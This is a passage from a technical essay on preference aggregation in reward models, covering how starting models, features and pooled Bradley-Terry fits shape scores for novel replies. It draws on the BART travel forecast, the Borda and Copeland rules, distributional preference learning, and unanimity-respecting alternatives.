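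The two families' rankings differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models weren't just favouring certain words regardless of the question. The difference also appeared among the top-ranked words, which matter most if a developer trains a system to produce high-scoring replies. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about individual goals. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

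Christian and colleagues trained their own small Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models on identical data, saving a copy of each after every 1,000 training steps to track the difference between them. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the start, shrank over the first four copies, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never disappeared.

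The narrowing shows that the respondents' answers contained some information about these values, since the two models would probably not have converged otherwise. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model did the same for words such as "families". The values were therefore weakly identified rather than unidentified, and more data could help.

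It did help in a second set of experiments, which used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another source. About 100,000 or more seemed necessary to reduce the difference between Gemma and Llama. That figure probably doesn't generalize. When Christian and colleagues tried a third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between it and either of the others. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a technique designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

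All this concerns one contrast between two kinds of value, and there may be many others that the comparisons barely cover. A developer who wants a novel option's score to reflect the respondents should therefore treat the choice of starting model as a choice about values. Training from two or three starting models and comparing their scores would at least show where the respondents' answers don't settle the score and the starting model affects it.

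### Forecasting a railway before it opened

Economists faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction around San Francisco and nobody had yet commuted on it. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work. The economist Daniel McFadden and his team tried to improve on this with a model of individual choices. He reports in ACCESS Magazine (2002) that they forecast 6.3%, and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

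The method was multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. If option i has score Vᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

P(i) = e^Vᵢ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + … + e^Vₙ)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The scores are weighted sums of features such as cost, time in the vehicle, walking time and the wait for a bus. Researchers estimate the weights from journeys people already make. They then work out the same features for the new railway, add it to the list of options and recalculate everyone's choices.

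Kenneth Train, who worked on the validation, reports the details in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977). The model was fitted to 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car or took a bus. When Train applied it to a sample of workers surveyed after BART had opened, the results were much less impressive than the famous figures.

| How people reached BART | Predicted share of all workers | Actual share |
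|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Total | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The model predicted nearly twice as many BART passengers as there were, and about twelve times as many who walked to the station. Train then removed walking to BART from the model, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it. The model now predicted a 6.3% share for the rest of BART, against an actual 6.2%. McFadden's account gives these same figures, and the same shares for cars and buses. So the close agreement comes from a calculation that leaves out the model's worst error, which Train could identify only once BART was running.

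Train's explanation is that travelling by BART had attributes that none of the older options had. The model included a constant for each option to cover everything that the listed features left out. Nobody had used BART yet, so Train could not estimate its constants and used the bus constants instead. When he fitted a new model to choices made after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus. Some unlisted attribute was putting people off, and Train could not have measured it from data about buses.

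The weights on shared features held up better. Train tested whether people valued four of these features, including walking time and time on board, differently for BART and buses, and found no significant difference. McCarthy (1982), in *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, also concluded that the coefficients of a pre-BART model could be used for a later period. Part of the remaining error probably came from the feature values, because the walking times to buses in the later sample appear to have been too short.

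McFadden admits in ACCESS Magazine that his team were partly "right for the wrong reasons" because they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. He adds that economists have since learned to forecast demand for new products better by asking people what they would choose in carefully described hypothetical situations. The equivalent for a reward model is to write replies with the new attribute and ask people to compare them before relying on the model's score.

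### A second, identical bus

Multinomial logit can handle a new option only because it assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence from irrelevant alternatives. Unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, it concerns changes to the list of options. Train writes that, without this property, researchers could not have forecast demand once BART became an option.

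The classic counterexample, described in Germán Rodríguez's lecture notes, involves a train, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose half of travellers take the train and half take the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. People who preferred the train have no reason to switch, so the train should keep its half and the two buses should share the rest. But the model has to keep the odds between the train and the red bus at one to one, and it gives both buses the same score, so it predicts a third for each option. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* uses a car instead of the train, and describes the assumption as too strong in many cases.

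This problem arises because the formula uses only the options' scores and ignores how similar the options are to one another. Better features would not solve it. Even if the model describes the two buses perfectly, with identical features and identical scores, the problem remains.

One remedy is to divide the choice into stages. Train tried a model in which people first choose between driving, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a particular kind of public transport. In this model, the appeal of public transport as a whole depends on the option within it that the person is most likely to pick. In the bus example, a second identical bus would leave the train's share at one half. But on the BART data, this model still overpredicted the use of public transport by 35%, compared with 37% for the original model. A second two-stage model overpredicted it by 22%. Train concluded that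 similarity between options was not the main cause of the error.

For ranking, the damage is limited in one respect. If a reward model's scores are already fixed, adding a blue bus does not change the gap between the train and the red bus. The problem appears when a developer turns scores into choices from a list. Suppose a system picks replies with probabilities given by the logit formula, and that a distinctive reply has the same score as ten near-copies of another. The distinctive reply's chance of selection is one in eleven, though it would be one in two if the near-copies counted as one option. (Near-copies in the training comparisons can also change the scores themselves, which is a separate problem.)

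### Richer features and hidden disagreement

So far, the features have had to extend the preferences of one respondent, or of several who agree. When respondents disagree, the features also determine which disagreements a model can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates this with three replies described by two yes-or-no features: y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Two thirds of preferences favour y₁ over y₂, two thirds favour y₂ over y₃, and two thirds favour y₃ over y₁, so the majorities form a Condorcet cycle.

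If the model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish y₁ from y₃ and must give them the same score, although two thirds of preferences favour y₃. With both features, the model can distinguish all three replies, but it still can't match the majorities. A two-thirds majority requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69 points, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08. But they add up to zero for any set of scores, because each reply's score is added once and subtracted once.

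Dong and colleagues separate these two kinds of failure. Let L(r) be the average loss of a reward model r, and L* the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the exact preference share for every pair and doesn't have to express it through scores. The difference between them, the excess loss, splits exactly into two parts:

L(r) − L* = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ F(Δr))]

Here p is the true share of people who prefer one reply to another, and p_φ is the average share across all pairs with the same features φ as this one. F(Δr) is the share implied by the gap in scores under the Bradley-Terry formula. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the error from using one probability when another is correct and is zero when they are equal. E is the average over random pairs.

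The first part is the embedding loss, the error from merging options that people distinguish. It falls or stays the same as finer features are added. The second is the agreement cost, which arises when the remaining distinctions don't fit on a single scale. Finer features can raise it by revealing cycles that coarser ones averaged away. A model with no features has no agreement cost, because it treats every pair as evenly split.

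Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

L(r) − L* ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × C

The first term reflects the error from distinctions that the model's features lose, and it grows with e, the average squared difference between p and p_φ. The second reflects the error from strong cycles that the features preserve. It depends on C, the weighted probability that three randomly drawn replies form a cycle in which every majority is at least ½ + δ, where δ is any margin the developer chooses between 0 and ½. The weight is the smallest value of p_φ(1 − p_φ) among the three pairs, and ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the score gap that such a majority would require. The bound applies to models whose implied shares are no more lopsided than p_φ.

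Adding features can reduce embedding loss and raise agreement cost without increasing their total. In the three-reply example, the lowest excess loss is about 0.057 for each pair of different replies, whether the model uses one feature or both. Adding the second feature changes all of it from embedding loss to agreement cost. More generally, a model can still assign any scores it could assign using coarse features after the developer adds finer ones. As long as the developer can choose freely among those scores, adding features can't increase the lowest possible loss on the same comparisons.

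In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the sum of embedding loss and agreement cost was often lowest when the model used an intermediate number of dimensions to describe items. They used synthetic data and three real datasets: joke ratings from Jester, rankings of sushi types, and human judgements of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. They described the real items with pretrained text encoders and varied how many dimensions of the description the model could use. They then grouped items with the same features and fitted one score to each group. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. If the larger descriptions kept every distinction in the smaller ones, a better-fitted model could have avoided the later rise in the total, so that rise must come from how the scores were fitted or from errors in the estimates.

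Such a rise could still matter to a developer, who never has a perfectly fitted model. Dong and colleagues also show that training the features and scores together, while shifting the supply of replies towards high-scoring ones, is not guaranteed to reduce either part of the loss. In their synthetic test, the total excess loss grew over ten rounds. But the experiments on real data measured how well models fitted preferences over known items, and did not test which number of dimensions works best for options that nobody has compared.

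For novel options, the good reasons to limit the features are that more features require more answers and leave more directions for regularisation or pretraining to fill. A low agreement cost is a poor reason, because a coarse description can achieve it by hiding disagreement. In the three-reply example, the one-feature model has no agreement cost, yet it treats y₁ and y₃ as equal when two thirds of preferences favour y₃.

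A developer might instead start with how future options are likely to differ. If replies will vary in tone but the model has no feature for tone, the model cannot take it into account. If the feature exists but tone never varies in the comparisons, the penalty or the starting model determines the feature's weight. The developer therefore needs both a feature for tone and some comparisons in which tone changes while the steps and warnings stay the same.

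## Fitting one model to everyone's comparisons

After choosing the features and collecting the comparisons, a developer usually pools everyone's answers and fits a single reward model to them. The model has no record of who gave which answer. This hardly matters when respondents agree, but when they disagree, fitting the model resolves the disagreement by a particular voting rule that the developer may never have considered.

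### The voting rule inside the fit

The rule is easiest to see without features. Suppose every option can have any score at all, and the developer has enough answers to know P(x, z), the share of respondents who prefer x to z, for every pair. Suppose too that the developer formed the pairs by drawing options at random from a pool in which some options may be more common than others. The Borda score of x is its average share of the vote against an option z drawn from that pool:

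B(x) = E[P(x, z)]

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options exactly by their Borda scores. The proof, as Halpern and colleagues present it, takes only a few lines. Write σ(t) for the Bradley-Terry probability at a score gap of t. Raising r(x) slightly changes the average loss at a rate proportional to

E[σ(r(x) − r(z)) − P(x, z)]

At the lowest loss this rate is zero for every option, so

B(x) = E[σ(r(x) − r(z))]

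The right-hand side depends on x only through r(x), and it rises whenever r(x) rises. So x has a higher fitted score than y exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof needs the fitted scores to be finite, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, which predates the Bradley-Terry model.

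This unrestricted fit respects unanimity. If everyone prefers X to Y, then anyone who prefers Y to some third option also prefers X to it, provided their ranking is consistent. X therefore does at least as well as Y against every other option and wins every direct comparison with Y.

The fitted model can violate pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 60% of respondents rank three options x, y, z, and the other 40% rank them y, z, x. Majorities prefer x to y, y to z and x to z, so the majority ranking is x, y, z. Whether the fitted model produces the same ranking depends on how often z appears in the comparisons.

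| Share of z in the pool (rest split equally) | Borda score of x | Borda score of y | Borda score of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 33% | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

(These scores count a comparison of an option with itself as half a win.) If z makes up less than a fifth of the pool, x comes first. If it makes up more, y comes first, because everyone prefers y to z while only 60% prefer x to z. The developer can therefore change which option comes first by changing how often people see z, even if nobody's preferences change.

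In practice, the developer may not have decided that either. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same few answers. The number of near-copies of z in the pool may therefore reflect only how the model generates text. A weak answer that the model keeps rephrasing could put y ahead of x.

A reasonable argument for Borda is that it favours options that do fairly well against everything. Here y is nobody's last choice, whereas x is the last choice of 40%. Critics reply that Borda rewards blandness. It also gives people a reason to misreport their views. If z makes up a third of the pool, the 60% group could make its favourite, x, win by claiming to prefer z to y, which would cut y's score from 0.63 to 0.43.

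Small decisions about preparing the data can make the fitted model follow a rule other than Borda. Many developers record only the majority's answer for each pair, not the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, the same fitting procedure then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. Under that rule, x comes first because it beats both of the others.

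### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, look at the same result in terms of "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's inputs. The obvious example is the respondent's identity, but hidden context also includes the date, a lapse of attention, or the instructions a particular respondent was following.

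In one hypothetical example, a company's AI assistant helps American school students apply to college. The company asks its customers to compare replies, some of which mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer replies about other things, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

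Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of benefit when a reply mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain ten units. Mentioning it produces an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user. But the reply that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons with the reply that doesn't, and the pooled model is fitted only to the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when every option in the pool is equally likely, an option's Borda score is the average of its percentile ranks across the hidden contexts. A student who desperately needs a reply therefore counts the same as one who mildly prefers it, if both rank it first. They also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average benefit, so no fitting method can fix this in general. Ranking by Borda score does match ranking by average benefit if hidden context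 only adds noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option (under a mild further condition). That could be true of careless mistakes but not of income. They acknowledge that ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Their experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared an assistant's replies. In half the comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A model fitted to the combined data isn't given the question each respondent was answering, so the question is the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the fitted models on jailbreaks, prompts that other researchers had designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful replies. Each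 prompt had a safe reply and a harmful one, and they counted how often a model scored the harmful reply higher.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores in place of a single one. In one version, option x has a mean score μ(x) and a spread s(x), and the model assumes that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An option that often loses to poor options and often beats good ones gets a wide spread. The other version, called categorical, gives each option a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A cautious developer can then rank options by a low percentile of the range, which penalises options that look bad in some contexts.

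| Training data | Score used for ranking | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and spread: mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and spread: 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical: mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
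| Both | Categorical: 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking replies by the 1st percentile of their distributions. Ranking by the mean favoured the harmful reply more often than the ordinary pooled model did. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The distributional model gave the harmful reply a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the harmful reply's 1st percentile was lower.

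The method can also reveal that information is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores the model's inputs explained. With the mean-and-spread version, this was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could run this check without knowing the hidden context.

These results are encouraging for novel options, because the jailbreak replies came from outside the training data. But the model estimates both the mean and the spread from an option's features, so either may be wrong for an unfamiliar option. The formula also treats the scores of two options as independent, although one person judges both. Choosing the 1st percentile is a value judgement. It suits cases where one of the contexts is harm, but it would also penalize a reply that a few people dislike for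 trivial reasons.

### Reversing a view that everyone shares

A model that has to score new options must use the same few weights for all of them instead of giving each option its own independent score. As a result, it can rank one option below another even when everyone prefers the first.

Suppose the first feature of a reply is how blunt it is compared with a neutral tone, and the second is how many sources it cites. Respondents compare the replies a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Sixty percent of respondents have weights of (1, 1), so they like both bluntness and sources. The other 40% have weights of (−1, 0), so they dislike bluntness and don't care about sources. The developer has to score a new reply d = (−1, 5), which is a little gentler than neutral and cites five sources.

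| Reply | Features | Score from the 60% | Score from the 40% | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d (novel) | (−1, 5) | 4 | 1 | −0.27 |

Everyone likes d best, and the pooled model ranks it last.

The pooled scores come from weights of about (0.27, 0). All three recorded pairs split 60 to 40, with the larger group preferring a to b, b to c and a to c. On its own, a split of 60 to 40 would call for a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41 points. If the gaps from a to b and from b to c were both that large, the gap from a to c would be 0.81, which implies a 69% majority when the real one is 60%. The best compromise makes the two smaller gaps equal, at the value g that solves

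σ(g) + σ(2g) = 1.2

which is about 0.27. Replies a and b differ only by one unit of bluntness, so the weight on bluntness is 0.27. Replies b and c differ by one unit of bluntness and one source, and the gap between them is also 0.27, so nothing is left over for sources. The model gives sources no weight, although 60% of respondents like them and nobody dislikes them.

Reply d is one example of a general problem. The 40% welcome a change only if it makes a reply gentler, and the 60% welcome a gentler reply only if it adds enough sources to make up for the lost bluntness. Every change that both groups welcome therefore lowers bluntness. Because the pooled model rewards only bluntness, it reverses every unanimous preference between any two replies, including ones close to a, b or c. If all directions of change were equally likely, these reversals would make up a quarter of all comparisons. A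 linear model could do much better. With weights of (0.2, 0.6), it would match the majority on all three recorded pairs and rank d first.

The developer can't tell from the answers about a, b and c that everyone would like d. The 60% would have given the same answers if their weights had been (1, −0.5), and so would the 40% if theirs had been (−1, −1). With those weights everyone would rank d last, and the pooled model would be right. (For both groups, the change from a to d lies outside the cone of comparisons that their answers settle.) But the developer can't see this uncertainty in the pooled model. When respondents were unanimous about the wasps' nest, several sets of weights fitted equally well, and the result depended on a penalty or the starting model. Here the disagreement gives the loss a single lowest point, so only one set of weights fits best.

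### When the agreement is in the data

If the trouble were only that nobody had asked about d, more comparisons might solve it. Ge and colleagues constructed a case where the agreement is on record and the fit reverses it anyway. They added a near-copy of each reply, a tiny distance ε away:

- a′ = a + (−ε, 0)
- b′ = b + (−ε, 0)
- c′ = c + (−ε, kε)

All three copies are slightly less blunt than the originals, and c′ also has slightly more of the second feature. If k is 2 and ε is 0.01, then c′ is (−0.01, 0.02). Both the 60% and the 40% score c′ at 0.01 and c at zero, so everyone prefers c′ to c, and this time the dataset includes their answers. The groups disagree on the other 14 pairs.

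Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all 15 pairs gives weights of about 0.26 on bluntness and 0.02 on sources. The weight on sources is now positive, but c′ still scores about 0.002 points below c. To rank the two correctly, the model would need a weight on sources of more than half its weight on bluntness, however small ε is. But the unanimous pair influences the fit less as ε shrinks, because the features of c′ and c hardly differ. The options in the disputed pairs differ much more, so those pairs largely determine the weights. With these numbers, the reversal disappears once ε exceeds roughly 0.04.

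The same case violates pairwise majority consistency. The majority ranking is a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. A linear model with weights of (1, 1) can produce this ranking, but the fit returns a different one.

The printed proof by Ge and colleagues mistakenly takes k to be between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, the 60% would score c′ at −0.005 and prefer c, so there would be no unanimous view to reverse. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that k must be above 1 for these respondents and uses 2. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note an incorrect value in the proof and say that correcting it establishes the result.

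A difference of 0.002 points between two nearly identical replies would do little harm on its own. But in a linear model, the error applies to every option in the same direction from c and grows in proportion to distance. The reply (−1, 2) is a hundred times as far from c as c′ is. Everyone prefers it to c by a full point, but the model scores it 0.21 points lower than c.

### How general the failure is

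Ge and colleagues use this construction to prove a theorem about any linear model that a developer fits by minimising a loss, provided the loss meets two conditions. First, some score gap must have a lower loss than a gap of zero. Second, the loss must be convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards, and it must either be strictly convex or never fall as the rejected option's score rises relative to the preferred one's. The logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions, as do the other common choices. For every such loss, there are options and respondents for which the fit violates unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem assumes that every respondent has ranked every option and that each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features, so neither sparse data nor inconsistent respondents cause these violations.

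Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to an effective limit on the model's weights. When two groups disagree about a pair, the loss includes a penalty for each side, and one of these penalties grows as the gap between the two options' scores widens. Large weights therefore increase the loss, which limits them much as if the developer had capped them. As in their one-respondent example, the model then prioritizes pairs whose features differ widely, and directions that many comparisons share, over a pair whose features barely differ, even if everyone agrees on that pair.

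They also show that the failure requires enough options relative to the number of features. With two features and three options that aren't on one line, a linear model can produce any score gaps, so the fit is the same as the unrestricted one and respects unanimity. With four options, the fit can violate unanimity. More generally, if there are d features and at most d + 1 options, and the options are affinely independent, the fit can't reverse a unanimous view about the recorded options. This guarantee doesn't extend to novel options. Replies a, b and c meet the condition, but the model fitted to them ranked d last.

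More flexible models can still violate both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, with only two features and three respondents, two of whom share the same view. Their construction needs 8 options for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer can violate unanimity, for any fixed width of at least two units and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that this extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed design, the kind of network behind modern language models.

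These results start from a fixed model and construct data on which it fails, whereas a developer usually has a fixed dataset and chooses the model. A model flexible enough to give every recorded option its own score will rank those options by Borda score and respect unanimity among them. The constructed datasets also grow quickly with the size of the model. By the formula in the proof, the dataset for a network with 100 hidden units contains about 1.5 million carefully placed options, though a smaller set might be enough. So for large networks, the theorems show that fitting by loss offers no guarantee against reversals, but they don't show that reversals are common.

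Rawat simulated this failure with imperfect data, using the six replies with ε = 0.01 and k = 2, the same 60–40 split, and respondents who made random errors. In each of 30 runs he fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model, with between 5 and 2,000 comparisons of each pair. The share of runs that violated the axioms rose with the number of comparisons, and at 2,000 per pair every run violated both. Smaller samples sometimes produced the right order by luck. The practical damage was limited for someone who wanted only the best of the six, because the fit usually ranked reply a first, as did an alternative rule that always respects unanimity.

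### How often it happens in real data

Someone chose the positions of the options in these cases to produce the failure, the near-copies have to be very near, and perfect agreement is rare in a large group. This makes the cases somewhat contrived, especially the near-copies, though these aren't unusual when a language model writes the options. Reply d is less contrived, since it needed only three ordinary comparisons, two groups with different tastes and a novel option that pleased them both.

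Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons reverses a group's preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground by writing statements about a disputed question. The dataset has 2,710 elections, each with five people ranking four statements. For each trial, they sampled 500 elections, described the 2,000 statements with embeddings of 768 numbers, and fitted one linear Bradley-Terry model to all the elections in the sample. On average, the model reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority did.

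Their totals imply that the five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, or roughly 760, so 2.24% is about 17 reversals. An unrestricted fit would have made none, because it ranks by Borda score. The reversals must therefore come from using one set of weights for 500 different questions, or from the fitting procedure stopping before it reached the best weights. The figure for majorities is harder to interpret, because Borda scores can contradict a majority even when the features play no part, and with five people a majority may be only three to two.

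The rate could differ elsewhere for several reasons. Developers usually train networks much larger than a linear model on fixed embeddings. In simulations by Nasipuri and colleagues, the linear Bradley-Terry model reversed more pairs as respondents' rankings became more varied. Most importantly for novel options, the participants had ranked every statement in the test, and the model had been fitted to those same rankings, so its error rate could well be higher on statements that nobody had ranked.

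Nasipuri and colleagues also fitted linear models to the same statements by a method that penalises reversals directly. The best of these reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the majority ones. Weights that preserved nearly all of the recorded agreement therefore existed, but minimising the Bradley-Terry loss didn't find them, so the embeddings were not the main obstacle.

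## Changing the rule or the data to respect agreement

To find weights that respect more of the recorded agreement, a developer can replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a different aggregation rule, or keep the loss and change the comparisons it uses. Most of these changes preserve agreement only on options people have compared.

### Fitting to majorities alone

The smallest change is to fit the model only to the majority's answer on each pair, as many developers already do. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model fitted this way satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Suppose some weights reproduce the whole majority ranking. Multiplying those weights by a large enough number brings the total loss as close to zero as desired. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, so minimizing the loss can't produce that ranking.

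Unanimity can still fail, and a better loss function wouldn't prevent it. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some group of respondents. Their example has four features and nine replies. Four replies are specialists, each with one unit of a single feature, and four are their opposites, each with minus one unit. The ninth is an all-rounder with a fifth of a unit of every feature. Each of five respondents ranks one specialist first and the all-rounder second. No more than two respondents rank the same specialist first, so the all-rounder wins every majority vote.

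But a weighted sum can't rank the all-rounder first. The all-rounder's score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four fifths of the largest weight, ignoring signs. The specialist for that feature, or its opposite if the weight is negative, scores the full size of that weight.

Any linear model must therefore rank something above the all-rounder. Suppose it is specialist 1. The same majorities could have come from five respondents whose favourites are specialists 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, all of whom prefer the all-rounder to specialist 1. A rule that uses only majorities can't distinguish this group from one in which specialist 1 is somebody's favourite, so it ranks specialist 1 above the all-rounder even when everyone disagrees. A similar group exists for every other reply that the model might rank above the all-rounder.

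### Filling the ranking one place at a time

Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that also takes account of which pairs everyone ranks the same way. Like the Copeland rule, it favours options that win many majority votes, but it chooses only among rankings that some weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.

For example, suppose three people compare five replies about the wasps' nest.

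| Reply | Steps | Warnings | Sources | Majority votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first respondent has weights of (10, 2, 1) and ranks the replies F, M, G, H, N. The second has weights of (2, 10, 1) and ranks them G, M, F, H, N. The third has weights of (2, 1, 10) and ranks them H, M, F, G, N. They agree only that N is worst.

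The rule starts with first place and tests the replies in order of majority votes won, beginning with M. For M to outscore F, G and H, the sum of the three weights would have to exceed four times each weight. Adding those three inequalities shows that three times the sum would exceed four times the sum, which is possible only if the sum is negative. M would then score below N, so no weights put M on top. F is next, and the first respondent's weights put it on top, so F takes first place. For second place the rule tests M again, and M passes. G, H and N fill the remaining places, which gives the first respondent's ranking.

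Two of the three people prefer M to F, so the rule's ranking goes against a majority. This doesn't violate pairwise majority consistency, because no linear model can produce the majority ranking M, F, G, H, N.

Ge and colleagues prove four guarantees for the options on the list. The rule respects unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. If more than half of the respondents have the same favourite, that option comes first. If a respondent moves the winning option higher in their ranking, it still wins.

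The rule has moderate drawbacks. It can require about m²/2 tests for m options, or up to two million for 2,000 options. Each test is a linear program, in which a computer looks for weights that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The rule also lacks separability, so two groups of respondents can each produce the same ranking on their own but a different one when the developer combines their answers. Choosing the linear ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual preferences (a version of the Kemeny rule) would restore separability but violate unanimity.

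A more serious restriction is the assumption that every respondent's ranking comes from a weighted sum. This assumption guarantees that at least one suitable ranking exists, because any respondent's weights respect all the unanimous preferences. Without it, there may be none. Suppose warnings are the only feature and everybody prefers a reply with one warning to replies with none or two. No weight on warnings can rank that reply above both others, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then can't even fill first place.

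None of the four guarantees extends to novel options, because the rule chooses only a ranking, and many different weights produce the same one. The first respondent's weights of (10, 2, 1) give the ranking F, M, G, H, N, and so do weights of (100, 2, 1). Suppose the system then writes reply J, with three steps, four warnings and four sources. J is worth 42, 50 and 50 points to the three respondents, whose favourites so far were worth 40 each, so all of them would like J best. Weights of (10, 2, 1) also rank J first, but weights of (100, 2, 1) give J 312 points and F 400, which puts F above J even though all three respondents would prefer J.

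### Buying agreement with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption of linear respondents. They give each option c its own correction, called slack, on top of the weighted sum:

r(c) = w · x(c) + s(c)

Here x(c) is the option's list of features. With enough slack a developer could produce any ranking, so the method looks for the smallest total. It minimises the sum of |s(c)| over all options, subject to two conditions:

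- If everyone, or a majority, prefers a to b, then r(a) − r(b) must be at least a fixed margin η.
- Every weight must lie between −1 and 1. Otherwise, huge weights could make the slack look negligible.

When majority preferences form a cycle, they can't all be satisfied, so the method orders the options by how many majority votes they lose and drops the majority preferences that go against this order. It never drops a unanimous preference. The corrected scores respect unanimity and pairwise majority consistency whatever the respondents' preferences are, and any option that beats all the others comes first. The method also solves one linear program instead of thousands or millions.

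With a margin of 1, the five replies need a total slack of 2.5 points, all of it for M. The weights are 0.75 per step, 0.5 per warning and 0.25 per source, so F, G, H and N score 3, 2, 1 and 0. M scores 1.5 from its features, and the slack raises its score to 4.

The developer can't carry this slack over to unseen options. Suppose the system writes a reply with one step, one warning and two sources. All three people would prefer it to M, because it has everything M has plus one more source. Its features are worth 1.75 points, but it has no slack, so it scores far below M's 4. Removing the slack from M would put these two replies in the right order but would also move M below F and G, against the majority's preference.

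Slack may be more useful as a diagnosis. If M needs a large correction, the majority's view of M doesn't fit a weighted sum of the current features. In this example, the developer could add the smallest of the three counts as a fourth feature, with a weight of 2.5. M would keep its score of 4, and the new reply would score 4.25. The developer would have to test on other replies whether people value balance.

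The developer has to score new options with the weights alone, but the program above doesn't choose the weights for that purpose. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate this with one person and four options whose single feature is −3, −2, −1 or 60. The person ranks the option at −1 first, then −2, 60 and −3. A slightly negative weight gives the smallest total slack, about 3.03, but used alone it gets four of the six pairs wrong, while any positive weight would get only two wrong.

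Their second program therefore adds a charge for the weights' own errors. It minimises

Σ |s(c)| + λ Σ max(0, η − w · (x(a) − x(b)))

where the second sum covers every pair in which the respondents prefer a to b. A larger λ makes errors by the weights more expensive. With λ = 30, the program chooses a positive weight in the four-option example, and the total slack rises to 4.95.

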